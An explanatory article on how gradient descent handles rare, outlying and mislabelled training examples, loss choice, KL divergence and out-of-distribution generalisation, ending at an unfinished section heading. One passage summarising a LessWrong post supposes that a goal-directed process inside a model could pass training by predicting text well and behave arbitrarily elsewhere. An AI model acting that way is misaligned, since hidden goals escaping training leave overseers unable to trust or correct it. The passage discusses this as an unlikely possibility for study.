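# How gradient-based training treats rare and anomalous data, and whether it generalises beyond the training distribution

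## Loss, gradient and training distribution: the terms of the question

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has billions of them. It takes a stretch of text as input and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). A training program starts with random parameter values, compares the network's outputs with a set of examples, changes every parameter slightly in the direction that improves the fit, and repeats this many times. This process is called gradient-based training, and almost all current AI systems are made with it.

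People often infer from this description that training must smooth over whatever is unusual in the data, and that a trained network can produce nothing worthwhile beyond the data. If they are right, a model may be unable to answer questions about a disease that its training text mentions three times, or to prove a theorem that nobody has proved. But the inference depends on several words with more than one meaning, so those words need defining first.

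### One training step

Suppose someone wants to predict taxi fares from distance with the model fare = w × distance, where the single parameter w is a price per kilometre. The training data consists of four rides, and w starts at 1.

| Distance (km) | Fare paid | Prediction at w = 1 | Squared error | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | −8 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 | −18 |
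| 2 | 14 | 2 | 144 | −48 |
| *Average* | | | 39.5 | −19 |

The *loss* measures how badly the model fits the data. Here it is the squared error averaged over the rides, L(w) = (1/n) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)², where xᵢ is the distance and yᵢ the fare. The *gradient* is the slope of the loss, or how fast the loss rises as w rises. Each ride has its own *per-example gradient*, 2xᵢ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ), which determines the direction and size of the change in w that the ride would cause if it were the only one. A negative slope means that a larger w would lower the loss.

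A training step multiplies the average gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameter. With a learning rate of 0.05, the parameter moves from 1 to 1 − 0.05 × (−19) = 1.95, and the loss falls from 39.5 to about 25.5. The strange fourth ride supplied 48 of the 76 units of slope, so it accounts for about 63% of that step.

In a real network, the gradient has one entry per parameter, and the program usually computes it on a small random batch of examples. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, write the rule as θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L_B(θₜ), where θ stands for all the parameters, η for the learning rate and B for the batch. This is stochastic gradient descent, and most optimisers in use are variants of it. Language models also use a different loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the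 actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.001 gives a loss of 6.9. Training lowers the average loss over the text.

### Fresh data, and where it comes from

A low training loss does not show that a model has found a pattern, because a model with enough parameters could store the answers. The usual check is to test the model on examples kept out of training, but a small test is a poor measure of how it handles uncommon cases. Suppose two new rides from the same taxi company cost 3 for 1.5 km and 5 for 2.5 km. At w = 1.95 the average squared error on them is about 0.01, far below 25.5, but only because neither ride resembles the odd fourth one. If one ride in four costs 7 a kilometre, a larger test would include such rides and the error would rise.

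The *training distribution* is the probability distribution assumed to have produced the training examples. The check assumes the standard setting, described in *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in which training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. The generalisation error is then the average loss over an infinite stream of further examples from that distribution. Nobody knows the distribution's formula, so this error can only be estimated, using a test set. Lavie et al. also use "generalisation" to mean accurate prediction on new data from the same underlying distribution.

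Data from any distribution other than the training distribution is *out-of-distribution*. According to the textbook, we can't conclude anything about how well the model will do on such data without a further assumption about how the two distributions are related.

The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs or outputs to which it gives non-zero probability. For an ordinary die, the support is the numbers one to six, so seven lies outside it. Ten sixes in a row lie inside the support for ten throws, although most people will never see them. Similarly, a sentence can be missing from the training data and still lie within the support of the training distribution, so "the model has never seen this" is a much weaker claim than "this is outside the distribution". It is harder to determine what lies outside the support for text than for dice.

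### Inductive bias

Without the odd ride, three rides remain, each costing 2 a kilometre. The rule "fare = 2x" fits them perfectly. So does "fare = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)", because the extra term is zero at 1, 2 and 3 km. For a 40 km ride to the airport, the first rule gives 80 and the second gives 54,914. Both rules have zero training loss, so the training data doesn't show which is right.

The *inductive bias* is whatever makes a training method prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well. Part of it comes from the form of the model. Someone who allows only straight lines through zero will get 80. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of deep networks, which are biased towards building complicated functions by composing simpler ones. Another part comes from the training procedure. Lavie and colleagues note that in linear regression, gradient descent that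 starts with all parameters at zero arrives at the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared parameters. The corresponding idea for neural networks, that gradient descent tends towards "simpler" solutions, is still a hypothesis.

A preference for small parameters does not guarantee a sensible rule. When gradient descent fits a cubic curve to the three rides, starting with all coefficients at zero, it finds a curve with smaller coefficients than either rule above. That curve gives all three fares correctly but predicts a fare of about −6,138 for the airport ride.

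### Two meanings of "deviation"

The word "deviation" has two meanings when people say that training reduces deviation and that unusual data deviates. Gradient descent acts on the gap between a model's output and the data, as when the model predicts 2 for the fourth ride and the passenger paid 14. Unusual data differs from the rest of the data, as when that passenger paid 7 a kilometre and everybody else paid 2. Gradient descent has no separate instruction to make odd data points look like their neighbours.

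With a single parameter the two are hard to tell apart, since the model has no way to treat the fourth ride differently. But suppose this ride took place after midnight, and the model also receives the time and has a second parameter for a night surcharge. A rate of 2 and a surcharge of 10 then match all four fares exactly, so the loss is zero even though the fourth ride is still just as unusual.

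### Rare, outlying and mislabelled examples

"Unusual" covers at least three things, and they call for different treatment.

A *rare example* is a valid example of a kind that seldom occurs in the data, such as a correctly labelled photograph of an okapi in a collection of animal pictures that are mostly of cats and dogs. An *outlier* lies far from the bulk of the data or has an unusually large effect on the loss, whether or not it is valid. Examples include a photograph so overexposed that nearly every pixel is white, and the 14-unit taxi ride. A *mislabelled example* has a wrong answer recorded as its label. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) list one from their experiments with film-review sentences, in which "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly" is labelled "negative".

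These categories overlap. The okapi may also be an outlier. The wording of the film sentence is ordinary, so only its label can make it an outlier, through its effect on the loss. Wrong labels are not unusual. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that on average at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten widely used test sets, based on an automatic search whose results people then checked.

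Networks treat these kinds of example differently, which is the best reason for keeping them apart. Maini and colleagues trained networks on one half of a dataset until they classified all of it correctly, then continued on the other half and recorded when each example from the first half was forgotten, meaning misclassified again. Mislabelled examples were forgotten quickly and rare ones slowly, while examples that were merely complex, such as colour photographs mixed in with handwritten digits, mostly stayed correct. In one test, they gave random wrong labels to 10% of a set of small photographs. Forgetting time identified the wrong labels with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance, while measures taken during the first round of training scored between 0.58 and 0.90. Random wrong labels are probably easier to detect than human annotators' errors, so the method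 may work less well on those errors.

### Two meanings of "heavy-tailed"

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* when its rare or extreme cases together make up a substantial share of the total. In writing about neural networks, the term may describe how often things occur or how large they are.

The classic case for frequencies is *Zipf's law*: the k-th most common word in a body of text has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. In the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. The fit is approximate, since the law would predict about 23,000 for "and", given the count for "the". The many items that each occur seldom are called the *tail*. In a vocabulary of 100,000 words that followed the law exactly, each word beyond the thousandth would make up less than 0.01% of the text, but together these words would make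 up about 38%. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, contrast this with a problem of two classes in a ratio of 99 to 1, where a model can fail on the whole minority class with little effect on the average loss. In language, low-frequency words can account for most of the data, so a model that failed on them would also have a poor average loss.

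A gradient can itself be anomalous in size. In *SPAM*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tracked the gradients of language models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters over their first 1,000 training steps. They counted a gradient entry as a spike when it exceeded 50 times its average size, and they found spikes up to 1,000 times the typical gradient in two model families and on two text collections. A spike does not necessarily come from a rare example, because the measurements cover whole batches. A batch with a huge gradient can contain common words, and a rare word may produce only a modest gradient. The cleaner text collection produced fewer spikes, but they still occurred.

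### The inference

With these terms the inference takes four steps. The wording is a reconstruction and belongs to no one author.

1. Training pulls a model's outputs towards its data.
2. So it averages away whatever is unusual in the data.
3. The loss contains no term for cases outside the data.
4. So a trained model cannot be right about such cases, and cannot find anything there that is better than what the data contains.

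The taxi example shows why this is persuasive. Repeating the training step on the original four rides makes w converge to about 3.11, a price per kilometre that none of the passengers paid. The loss does not include the airport ride, and two rules that fit the ordinary rides equally well differ on it by more than 54,000.

The move from (1) to (2) switches from one meaning of "deviation" to the other, and the night surcharge is a case where (1) holds and (2) fails. Step (3) is true, but it is true of every case that was not a training example, including the new rides from the same company on which the model did well. If a model failed on every case that had no term in the loss, no model would ever pass a test on new data. Anyone arguing for (4) therefore has to show that the inductive bias that lets a model generalise from its examples to other cases inside the distribution fails outside it.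 That may be true, but it depends on the model and on how the new cases differ from the training distribution, and the definition of a loss does not settle it.

Jeremy Howard, who co-developed ULMFiT, an early method for training a language model on general text and then adapting it to a specific task, defends this conclusion. In a March 2026 interview, *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding*, he addressed whether language models can extrapolate outside their training distribution and said, "The answer is no, they can't." He argues that a fitted curve shoots off in wild directions beyond the region that the data covers, and that a language model does the same in many more dimensions. The cubic taxi fare behaves this way, but the straight line, which is also a fitted curve, does not.

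Howard's position is milder than that one sentence suggests. He added that the training distribution is so big, and there are so many ways to interpolate within it, that nobody yet knows where the limits are. He considers combining remembered things in interesting ways a kind of creativity, and thinks language models are quite good at it. A little later he softened "can't" to "it can do it, but it won't do it well". His evidence comes from his own research, where several times a day he sees a model go from very clever to missing the most basic facts about how the world works, and concludes that he has left the training distribution. This deserves weight as a report of what happens at the edge of a field, but it is weaker as a test of his conclusion, because he also uses the failure as the sign that the problem was outside the distribution.

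## What the minimum of a loss keeps and what it averages away

Suppose 100 households have flood insurance, and in one year 99 of them claim nothing while one claims 100. The single number that best predicts a household's claim depends on the loss. Three common losses give 1, 0 and about 0.01, so the one large claim affects the prediction a good deal under the first loss and not at all under the second.

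### Means, medians and a compromise

If the claims are yᵢ and the prediction is m, the squared error summed over the households is Σ(yᵢ − m)², and its slope is −2Σ(yᵢ − m). At the minimum the slope is zero, so the errors above and below m cancel, which happens only when m is the mean. Here the mean is 1, and it comes entirely from the flood. An insurer who charges every household 1 collects exactly enough to pay for the flood. Squared error has averaged the flood away in the sense that no household actually claimed 1.

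Under absolute error, Σ|yᵢ − m|, every claim below m adds 1 to the slope and every claim above m subtracts 1, however far away it is. The sum is therefore smallest at the median, which is 0. An insurer charging the median would collect nothing and owe 100 in claims.

The Huber loss, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, is a compromise between squared and absolute error. For an error u and a threshold a, it equals ½u² when |u| ≤ a and a|u| − ½a² when |u| is larger, so the slope grows with the error up to the threshold and then stays constant. With a threshold of 1, the flood pulls the prediction m up with a force of 1, and each of the other 99 households pulls it down with a force of m. These balance when 99m = 1, so m is about 0.01. If the flood had cost a million, the mean would be 10,000 and the Huber minimum would still be 0.01. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation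 with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2021) proves more generally that changes to a distribution further from the Huber minimum than the threshold do not move the minimum. It also shows that the minimum approaches the median as the threshold shrinks towards zero, and the mean as the threshold grows.

The right loss depends on how bad errors of different sizes are. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where Taggart works, scores forecasts of daily maximum temperature using a Huber loss with a 3°C threshold. Its staff had the impression that the public forgave errors of about 1°C and disliked errors of 4 or 5°C, but thought a 9°C error not much worse than an 8°C one. Neither squared nor absolute error matches this whole pattern.

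A poorly chosen loss can favour a forecaster who ignores rare large values. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset. One forecaster knew the process and predicted the exact mean for each day, while another always predicted 0.05. The second had a slightly lower average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) but a much higher squared error (7.61 against 5.07). Occasional large values pulled the mean far above the asset's value on a typical day, and allowing for those values does little to reduce absolute error.

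A neural network makes a separate prediction for each input, so averaging happens only among examples the model can't tell apart. If the data records that only the flooded house stands on the river bank, a flexible enough model can fit all 100 claims exactly under any of the three losses, as the taxi model did with its night surcharge.

### How much bad data an estimate survives

If a clerk typed 100 by mistake and there was no flood, then the mean of 1 is simply wrong. Statisticians measure resistance to such errors with the *breakdown point*, the largest share of the data that someone could replace with arbitrary values without being able to push the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean this share is zero, because one bad value can move it anywhere. The median of ten numbers survives four bad values, so its breakdown point is 0.4, as *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust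 location and scale estimators* (2019) calculates, and the figure approaches 0.5 as the sample grows. The Huber estimate has the same limit. (Other authors report the smallest share that does cause a breakdown, which makes the mean's figure 1/n.)

A high breakdown point limits how far bad data can move an estimate, but the estimate can still be wrong. An estimator that ignores the data and always returns 7 has a breakdown point of 1. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) points out this weakness of the measure for constant estimators in general. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (Klooster and Nielsen, 2025) shows that when the bad values all lie on one side, the median and the Huber estimate converge to the wrong value as the sample grows. Suppose 10% of a sample consists of errors that lie above all the valid data. About 56% of the valid data then lies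 below the sample median. If the valid data follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the median is about 0.14 too high.

The Tukey estimate avoids this, provided that the bad values are far enough away and not too numerous, and that the spread of the valid data is known. Its loss is flat for large errors, so a distant value has no influence on the estimate. This works well for typing errors but badly for real events such as floods, and the formula can't distinguish between them. Anyone who chooses such a loss is therefore assuming that extreme values are more likely to be mistakes than real events.

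### Cross-entropy keeps rare outcomes at their frequency

A language model gives a probability q(w) to every possible next token w instead of predicting a single number. Its usual loss is *cross-entropy*, the average of −log q(w) over the tokens that actually came next.

If the two claims, 0 and 100, are treated as two tokens, the loss is −0.99 log q(0) − 0.01 log q(100), which is lowest at q(0) = 0.99 and q(100) = 0.01. This minimum keeps both the value and the frequency of the flood claim, and gives no probability to the mean claim of 1.

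The same holds for any number of tokens. Let p(w) be the true probability of each continuation in a given context. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, set out the standard split of the expected loss into two parts:

−Σ p(w) log q(w) = −Σ p(w) log p(w) + Σ p(w) log [p(w)/q(w)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, its inherent unpredictability, which no model can change. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, KL(p‖q), which is never negative. Since log x ≤ x − 1, the sum Σ p log(q/p), which equals −KL(p‖q), is at most Σ(q − p). That is at most zero, and the sum reaches zero only if q equals p for every continuation. So the true distribution is the only minimum. A scoring rule with this property is called *strictly proper* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*).

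Minimising cross-entropy also produces an average. If each claim is written as a pair of numbers, (1, 0) for nothing and (0, 1) for a flood, the mean of the hundred pairs is (0.99, 0.01). This average still shows the rare case separately because it has its own entry, whereas squared error on the amounts averages all the claims on one scale.

The minimum preserves mistakes just as accurately. If annotators give 3% of the photographs of an animal the wrong label, and nothing in the pictures shows which ones, the model with the lowest possible loss gives the wrong label a probability of 3%.

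### How weak the pull is

Imagine that after a certain opening phrase the next word is "okapi" once in 1,000 times. A model at the exact minimum gives it a probability of 0.001. How much worse is a model that gives it one in a million, and spreads the difference over the other words in proportion? The loss on "okapi" itself rises from 6.9 to 13.8, but that happens once in 1,000 times, and the other words become very slightly more probable. The average loss rises by

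0.001 × ln(0.001/0.000001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.0069 − 0.0010 = 0.0059

in nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. Each further factor of ten costs only another 0.0023. A probability of exactly zero would cost infinitely much, because the first "okapi" would have infinite loss, but the last step of a standard language model turns scores into probabilities that are always positive, so in practice the penalty for "almost never" is the one that matters. And 0.0059 is the cost within this one context. If the opening phrase itself makes up a millionth of the text, the effect on the overall loss is a millionth of that.

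Ambiguous pronouns are common, and mistakes about them add more to the loss. Arora and Goyal discuss a sentence in which councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. People are certain who "they" are, so a model that gives each reading a probability of one half has an excess loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is more than 100 times the okapi figure. Lowering the average loss therefore tends to remove such errors long before it corrects the okapi error.

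A real model's loss is far enough above its minimum that it could include many errors on rare words. Arora and Goyal quote a formula fitted to the Chinchilla language models of 2022, in which the loss is 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 for N parameters and D training tokens. They interpret 1.61 as the entropy of the text and the rest as excess. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the excess is about 0.25 nats per token, roughly 40 times the loss added by the okapi error. This comparison is rough because the constants apply only to that family of models and nobody can measure the entropy of text from a corpus alone.

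It also shows a limit to how much can be missing. Suppose rare continuations together make up 20% of the text, and a model gives each of them a thousandth of its proper probability. This alone would add about 1.2 nats of excess loss, nearly five times the total in the formula. So a model with a low average loss can't have failed to learn the rare continuations as a group, although it may have failed to learn almost any particular one.

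Small errors in token probabilities also multiply, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Three tokens that each have a true probability of one in a thousand have a joint probability of one in a billion. If a model assigns each of them a probability of one in a million, it assigns the three together one in 10¹⁸.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

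KL divergence is not symmetric. *Forward* KL, the KL(p‖q) above, averages log(p/q) over the data, while *reverse* KL, KL(q‖p), averages log(q/p) over the model's outputs. The choice between them matters only when the model can't match the true distribution exactly, because an exact match makes both zero.

Suppose that after "Would you like some", the next word is "tea" 49.5% of the time, "coffee" 49.5% of the time and "gravel" 1% of the time. Suppose also that a limited model can produce only one of two distributions.

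| | Tea | Coffee | Gravel | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Narrow | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the broad distribution. Coffee makes up almost half the data, so giving it 1% raises the loss a lot, while giving gravel too much probability raises the loss only by leaving less for tea and coffee. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow distribution because it weights each error by how often the model outputs the word. The error on "coffee" therefore counts for little if the model hardly ever outputs it, while the error on "gravel" gets a weight of one half if the model outputs it half the time.

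In the okapi case, giving the word zero probability makes forward KL infinite but adds only 0.001 nats to reverse KL. Minimising forward KL therefore pushes a model to put some probability on everything that occurs in the data, even if some also goes to nonsense. A model trained to minimise reverse KL may instead give a valid case zero probability. Minimising cross-entropy on text is the same as minimising forward KL, since the entropy term is fixed. Some methods that score a model on its own outputs use reverse KL.

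### Pretraining compared to a gas

Pretraining is the long first stage of a language model's training, on a large body of general text. The pseudonymous writer porby has argued on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, that its outcome can be predicted in the same way as the behaviour of a gas. The pressure in a gas evens out even though nobody can calculate the path of every molecule. Similarly, porby can't say how individual parameters will move, but expects the model as a whole to approach an approximation of Bayesian inference over the training distribution. Bayesian inference means starting with probabilities for the possible explanations and updating them on the evidence. If part of the model's output is clearly worse than the best approximation that the architecture, training method and data allow, it is unstable, like a pocket of high pressure in a gas, and further training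 tends to correct it.

The unstable state, or pocket of pressure, is a gap between the model and the data, not an anomaly in the data. If a model gives "okapi" a probability of one in a million, closing the gap means raising that probability back to the word's frequency in the data, one in 1,000.

The part of the analogy about the minimum is a theorem. If the loss is an average over the true distribution, the model can represent that distribution, and training reaches the lowest possible loss, then the model matches the true frequencies in every context that occurs.

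None of these conditions holds exactly in practice. The data is finite. In 1,000 occurrences of the opening phrase, there is a 37% chance that "okapi" never follows, and if it never does, a perfect fit to that sample would give it a probability of zero. In the Bayesian version of the result, according to *basics of bayesian learning*, a post on LessWrong, enough data recovers the true distribution if the model includes it and gives it some probability at the start, but a network of limited capacity probably can't represent the full distribution of human text. Arora and Goyal assume perfect learning only in the limit where model and data both grow to infinity. Training runs also stop when the budget runs out, and gradient descent is not generally guaranteed to find the lowest point of a network's loss.

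porby's wording allows for much of this, since it compares a model only with the best that its architecture, training method and data permit. That makes the claim easier to defend and harder to test. When a model never learns a rare fact, one can call it a pocket that training hasn't yet removed, or one can say that this was the best the method could do. The gas analogy also suggests a brisk process, and the pull on a single rare word is anything but brisk.

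porby also names a more basic limit. The overall loss is a sum over contexts, in which each context's KL divergence counts in proportion to how often that context occurs. For a context that never occurs the weight is zero, so the model can do anything there without changing the loss. The two fare rules that agreed on three taxi rides and disagreed about the airport were in this position. In *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, porby notes that a predictive model gets a correct answer to compare with at every token, trillions of constraints in all, but that these do "not as heavily constrain out of distribution behavior". In principle, a process inside the model with goals of its own could survive by predicting the training text very well and behave arbitrarily elsewhere. porby considers this an unlikely thing for training to produce, and expects mostly badly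 calibrated nonsense outside the distribution. The post calls for experiments on the question, because its author knew of very little data.

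## How unusual examples act on individual training steps

Training runs stop before they reach a minimum, so what a model does with an unusual example also depends on the individual training steps. Each step averages the gradients of the examples in a batch. The effect of this averaging on an example that has nothing in common with the others is easiest to see in a model with two parameters.

### Nine examples and an odd one

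Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at zero. Nine of ten training examples have the loss ½(1 − a)², and the unusual one has the loss ½(1 − b)². With a learning rate of 1, a step on any of the nine alone would change the parameters by (1, 0), and a step on the unusual one alone would change them by (0, 1). A step on all ten together is the average of the ten individual steps, (0.9, 0.1).

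| Step | Change in a | Change in b | Error left on the nine | Error left on the odd one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.081 | 0.001 | 0.729 |
| 22 | almost 0 | 0.011 | almost 0 | 0.098 |

The gradient of an example shrinks as the model fits it. By the second step, the odd example moves the parameters as much as the other nine combined, and by the third step it moves them nine times as much as the others combined. Its error takes 22 steps to fall as low as theirs was after one. The model therefore learns it late, and stopping after five steps would leave 59% of its error.

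*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) proposes that neural networks find general patterns because similar examples have similar gradients. These add up in the average, so the parameters change fastest in directions that help many examples at once. For small steps, the fall in the loss is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. If m gradients of equal length all point the same way, the squared length of their sum is m² times that of one gradient, but if they are all at right angles to each other, it is only m times. With 1,000 examples, the loss therefore falls 1,000 times as fast when the gradients align. Chatterjee also argues that a direction supported by many examples is likely to help on new data, because removing any one example hardly changes it, whereas a direction supported by a single example disappears if that example is removed.

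The odd example in the table had a parameter to itself. Suppose instead that it shares a with the other nine examples and its loss is ½(1 + a)², so a = −1 fits it best, while a = 1 fits the others best. Training then settles at a = 0.8, and the odd example stays badly fitted. Its gradient still has size 1.8, but the other nine examples cancel it with gradients of 0.2 each in the opposite direction. A larger network can usually avoid this conflict, as the taxi model did with its night surcharge.

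### Clean labels before noisy ones

An image with a random wrong label shares little with other images that have the same label, so the hypothesis predicts that networks will learn it late. Researchers had observed this before the hypothesis was proposed. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained a small network for one pass through a set of handwritten digits, from each of 100 random starting points. The network got many of the same digits right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. When they replaced the images with random noise, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. They concluded that networks learn simple shared patterns first and memorise afterwards. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) considers the evidence for this order sufficient. *On the geometry of generalization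 and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) notes that in networks with only linear layers, which are simple enough to analyse exactly, training picks up the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first and fits noise late.

Chatterjee trained one network on five versions of the digits, with between 0 and 100% of the labels shuffled. It eventually fitted every version perfectly, including the wrong labels, but it learned the correct labels faster. With 25% or 50% shuffled, the correctly labelled digits contributed more to the fall in the loss at first, but the mislabelled ones contributed more after a few steps, as in the table above. This crossover did not occur with 75% shuffled, probably because so many labels were wrong. These gradient measurements came from a sample of 400 examples and 600 parameters, and Chatterjee describes the difference per example in the first ten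 steps as "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so".

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, ran a larger test using ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and ResNet-50, a standard image network. When half the images had random labels, the network again learned the correctly labelled ones much faster. They also estimated how many other images benefit when a training step lowers the loss on one image. In a sample of 50,000, each real photograph helped tens of others, while each image of pure noise helped only one or two. AlexNet, an older network, was an exception, because each noise image helped about 40 others at the measure's peak, even though gradients in the first layer were still unrelated to one another. Chatterjee and Zielinski call their measure a blunt instrument for this reason, and it can't yet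 be used to predict how well a network will generalise.

Chatterjee and Zielinski found that the images learned late were not harder in themselves, since they took no more steps than the early ones when the network was trained on a single image at a time. A network trained only on late images classified 17% of the early kind correctly, against 71% for a network trained on early images, so the late images poorly represented what most images look like. A correctly labelled okapi and a mislabelled cat may both be learned late because few other images resemble them. Learning time is therefore a poor way to separate rare examples from mislabelled ones. Maini and colleagues separated them better by the order in which networks forget them.

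### Removing the odd gradients

If weakly supported directions produce memorisation, removing them should prevent it. Chatterjee tested this with batches of 100 digits. For each parameter, he ranked the 100 per-example gradients and clipped the most extreme values at each end to the nearest remaining value. When he clipped two or more at each end, training accuracy never rose above the share of labels that were correct. With stronger clipping, accuracy peaked and then fell, partly because such steps no longer follow the slope of the loss.

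This takes too much computation for ImageNet, so Chatterjee and Zielinski computed the average gradient for each of three groups of 256 images and used the median of the three for every parameter. A change that appears in only one group's average then drops out, as the flood claim did under absolute error. When they replaced half the training images with noise, the model trained with ordinary averaging learned the real photographs first and the noise later, while the model trained with the median learned the photographs and almost none of the noise. The gap between training and test accuracy was 77 points with averaging and 26 with the median. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) describes an earlier paper by Zielinski and colleagues as the first large-scale confirmation of the coherent-gradients hypothesis.

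The result confirms that memorisation depends on weak directions, but it does not show that memorisation did much harm. Averaging reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so the 77-point gap between training and test accuracy means it scored about 23% on the test images. The median stayed below 50% in training, and its test accuracy was at most about 24%. Its gap was smaller almost entirely because it fitted less of the training data. On the original photographs, the median may have gained up to four points. The median also can't distinguish noise from a valid photograph that resembles no other, and fitting such photographs can be worthwhile.

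### Small groups with large, opposing gradients

The unusual examples discussed so far have little effect at the start of training, but others have a very large effect. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) trained ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10. This dataset contains small photographs in ten classes, such as planes, birds and frogs. Every step used all the training images, so the random choice of batches could not influence training.

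After each step, the researchers recorded how the loss on every image had changed and picked the images with the largest rises and falls. They sorted these into groups by eye and plotted the loss on twenty images from each group. The groups came in pairs. One pair was planes and other things against a sky background, and another was cars and trucks with prominent wheels and headlights. Very red images divided into cars and other things, and images with a grassy texture divided into frogs and other things.

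Rosenfeld and Risteski chose the images whose loss changed most, so large swings in loss were guaranteed. Their findings are that these images share a visible feature and that the losses of two groups with this feature move in opposite directions, neither of which the selection guarantees. They admit that the sorting is somewhat subjective, and they printed the unsorted images so that readers could judge for themselves.

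The sky images show how this works. At the start of training, a network has no features for telling a bird from a plane, but it already responds strongly to a large area of bright blue. Associating sky more strongly with planes lowers the loss on planes in the sky and raises it on birds in the sky by a similar amount. The two gradients soon balance, and the network assigns each class a probability that roughly matches its share of the images with sky. If the loss is pictured as a landscape over the parameters, this balance is the floor of a narrow valley. Moving sideways, so that sky counts more for or against "plane", raises the loss steeply, while moving along the floor improves the network in other ways.

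As training goes on, the network's response to the sky grows and the valley walls get steeper. In a parabolic valley with curvature h, each step multiplies the distance from the floor by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.1, a curvature of 15 gives a factor of −0.5, so each step overshoots the floor but lands closer to it. A curvature of 21 gives −1.1, so each step lands further away, on alternating sides. The steps diverge when the curvature exceeds 2/η, which is 20 here. The curvature of the whole loss is an average over examples, so it can reach 21 when 1% of the images have a curvature of 2,100 in this direction and the rest have none. The learning rate is then too high because of that 1%, though it would suit the other 99%.

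In the experiment, one step raised the probability of "plane" for every image with sky, and the next step lowered it again. The loss was high on planes in the sky, then on everything else in the sky, and these swings grew. At first they barely affected the overall loss because the groups were small, but eventually the overall loss spiked. Rosenfeld and Risteski describe two ways these swings can end. Either the large gradients from the badly fitted images force the network to rely less on the sky, which flattens the valley in the loss landscape, or the parameters jump to another part of the landscape.

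They tested this account by giving the network a plain block of sky colour during training. Its prediction swung between "plane" and other classes on successive steps, and its internal response to the block rose at first, then slowly declined. When they trained another network, VGG-11, with a learning rate too small to start the oscillation, the response kept growing. Oscillation may therefore help correct a shortcut that works for most images of sky. When the network relies on "sky means plane", the few images of birds against the sky have a high loss and large gradients, which push it towards better features than background colour.

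The same pattern occurred in several image networks. It also occurred with random batches of 128 images, although the groups alternated less regularly with those batches, and in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In GPT-2, one pair of opposing groups was passages with a colon before a new line and passages with a colon before "the". Neither is rare in English, so these are outliers only in their effect on the loss. In a small network fitted to a smooth curve, the opposing groups were neighbouring points on the curve, which nobody would pick out as unusual by looking at the data.

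Rosenfeld and Risteski describe their account as "current (incomplete) understanding" on their conference poster, and they do not define exactly what counts as a feature or an outlier. Their proof covers a two-layer linear network up to the point where oscillation would begin. They only conjecture that opposing groups are a direct cause of the instability seen in training generally, and they leave open whether reducing the influence of these groups is necessary for better training or merely accompanies it.

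### Opposition throughout a language model's data

In language models, gradients oppose one another far more widely. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and tracked the loss on individual tokens. If training lowers the loss on one token by 1.0 and raises it on another by 0.9, the total movement is 1.9 but the net gain is 0.1, so about 95% of the movement has cancelled out. Early in training, the cancelled share rose from roughly 50% to 95%, which by itself cuts progress by a factor of ten. The average size of the changes in token loss fell much less, from 0.75 to 0.5. Together, these two shifts abruptly slowed the improvement in loss.

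Mircea and colleagues found that tokens' gradients opposed each other during the slowdown, so a step that helped some tokens hurt others even without overshooting. Rising curvature does not explain the slowdown, because the curvature in the direction of the steps peaked beforehand and was falling by the time the slowdown came. In larger models, less of the change in loss cancelled out across tokens, perhaps because more parameters give more directions in which tokens can improve together. The study does not separate common tokens from rare ones, so we can't tell from it which kind gets worse when their gradients conflict.

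### What gradient clipping does to an outlier

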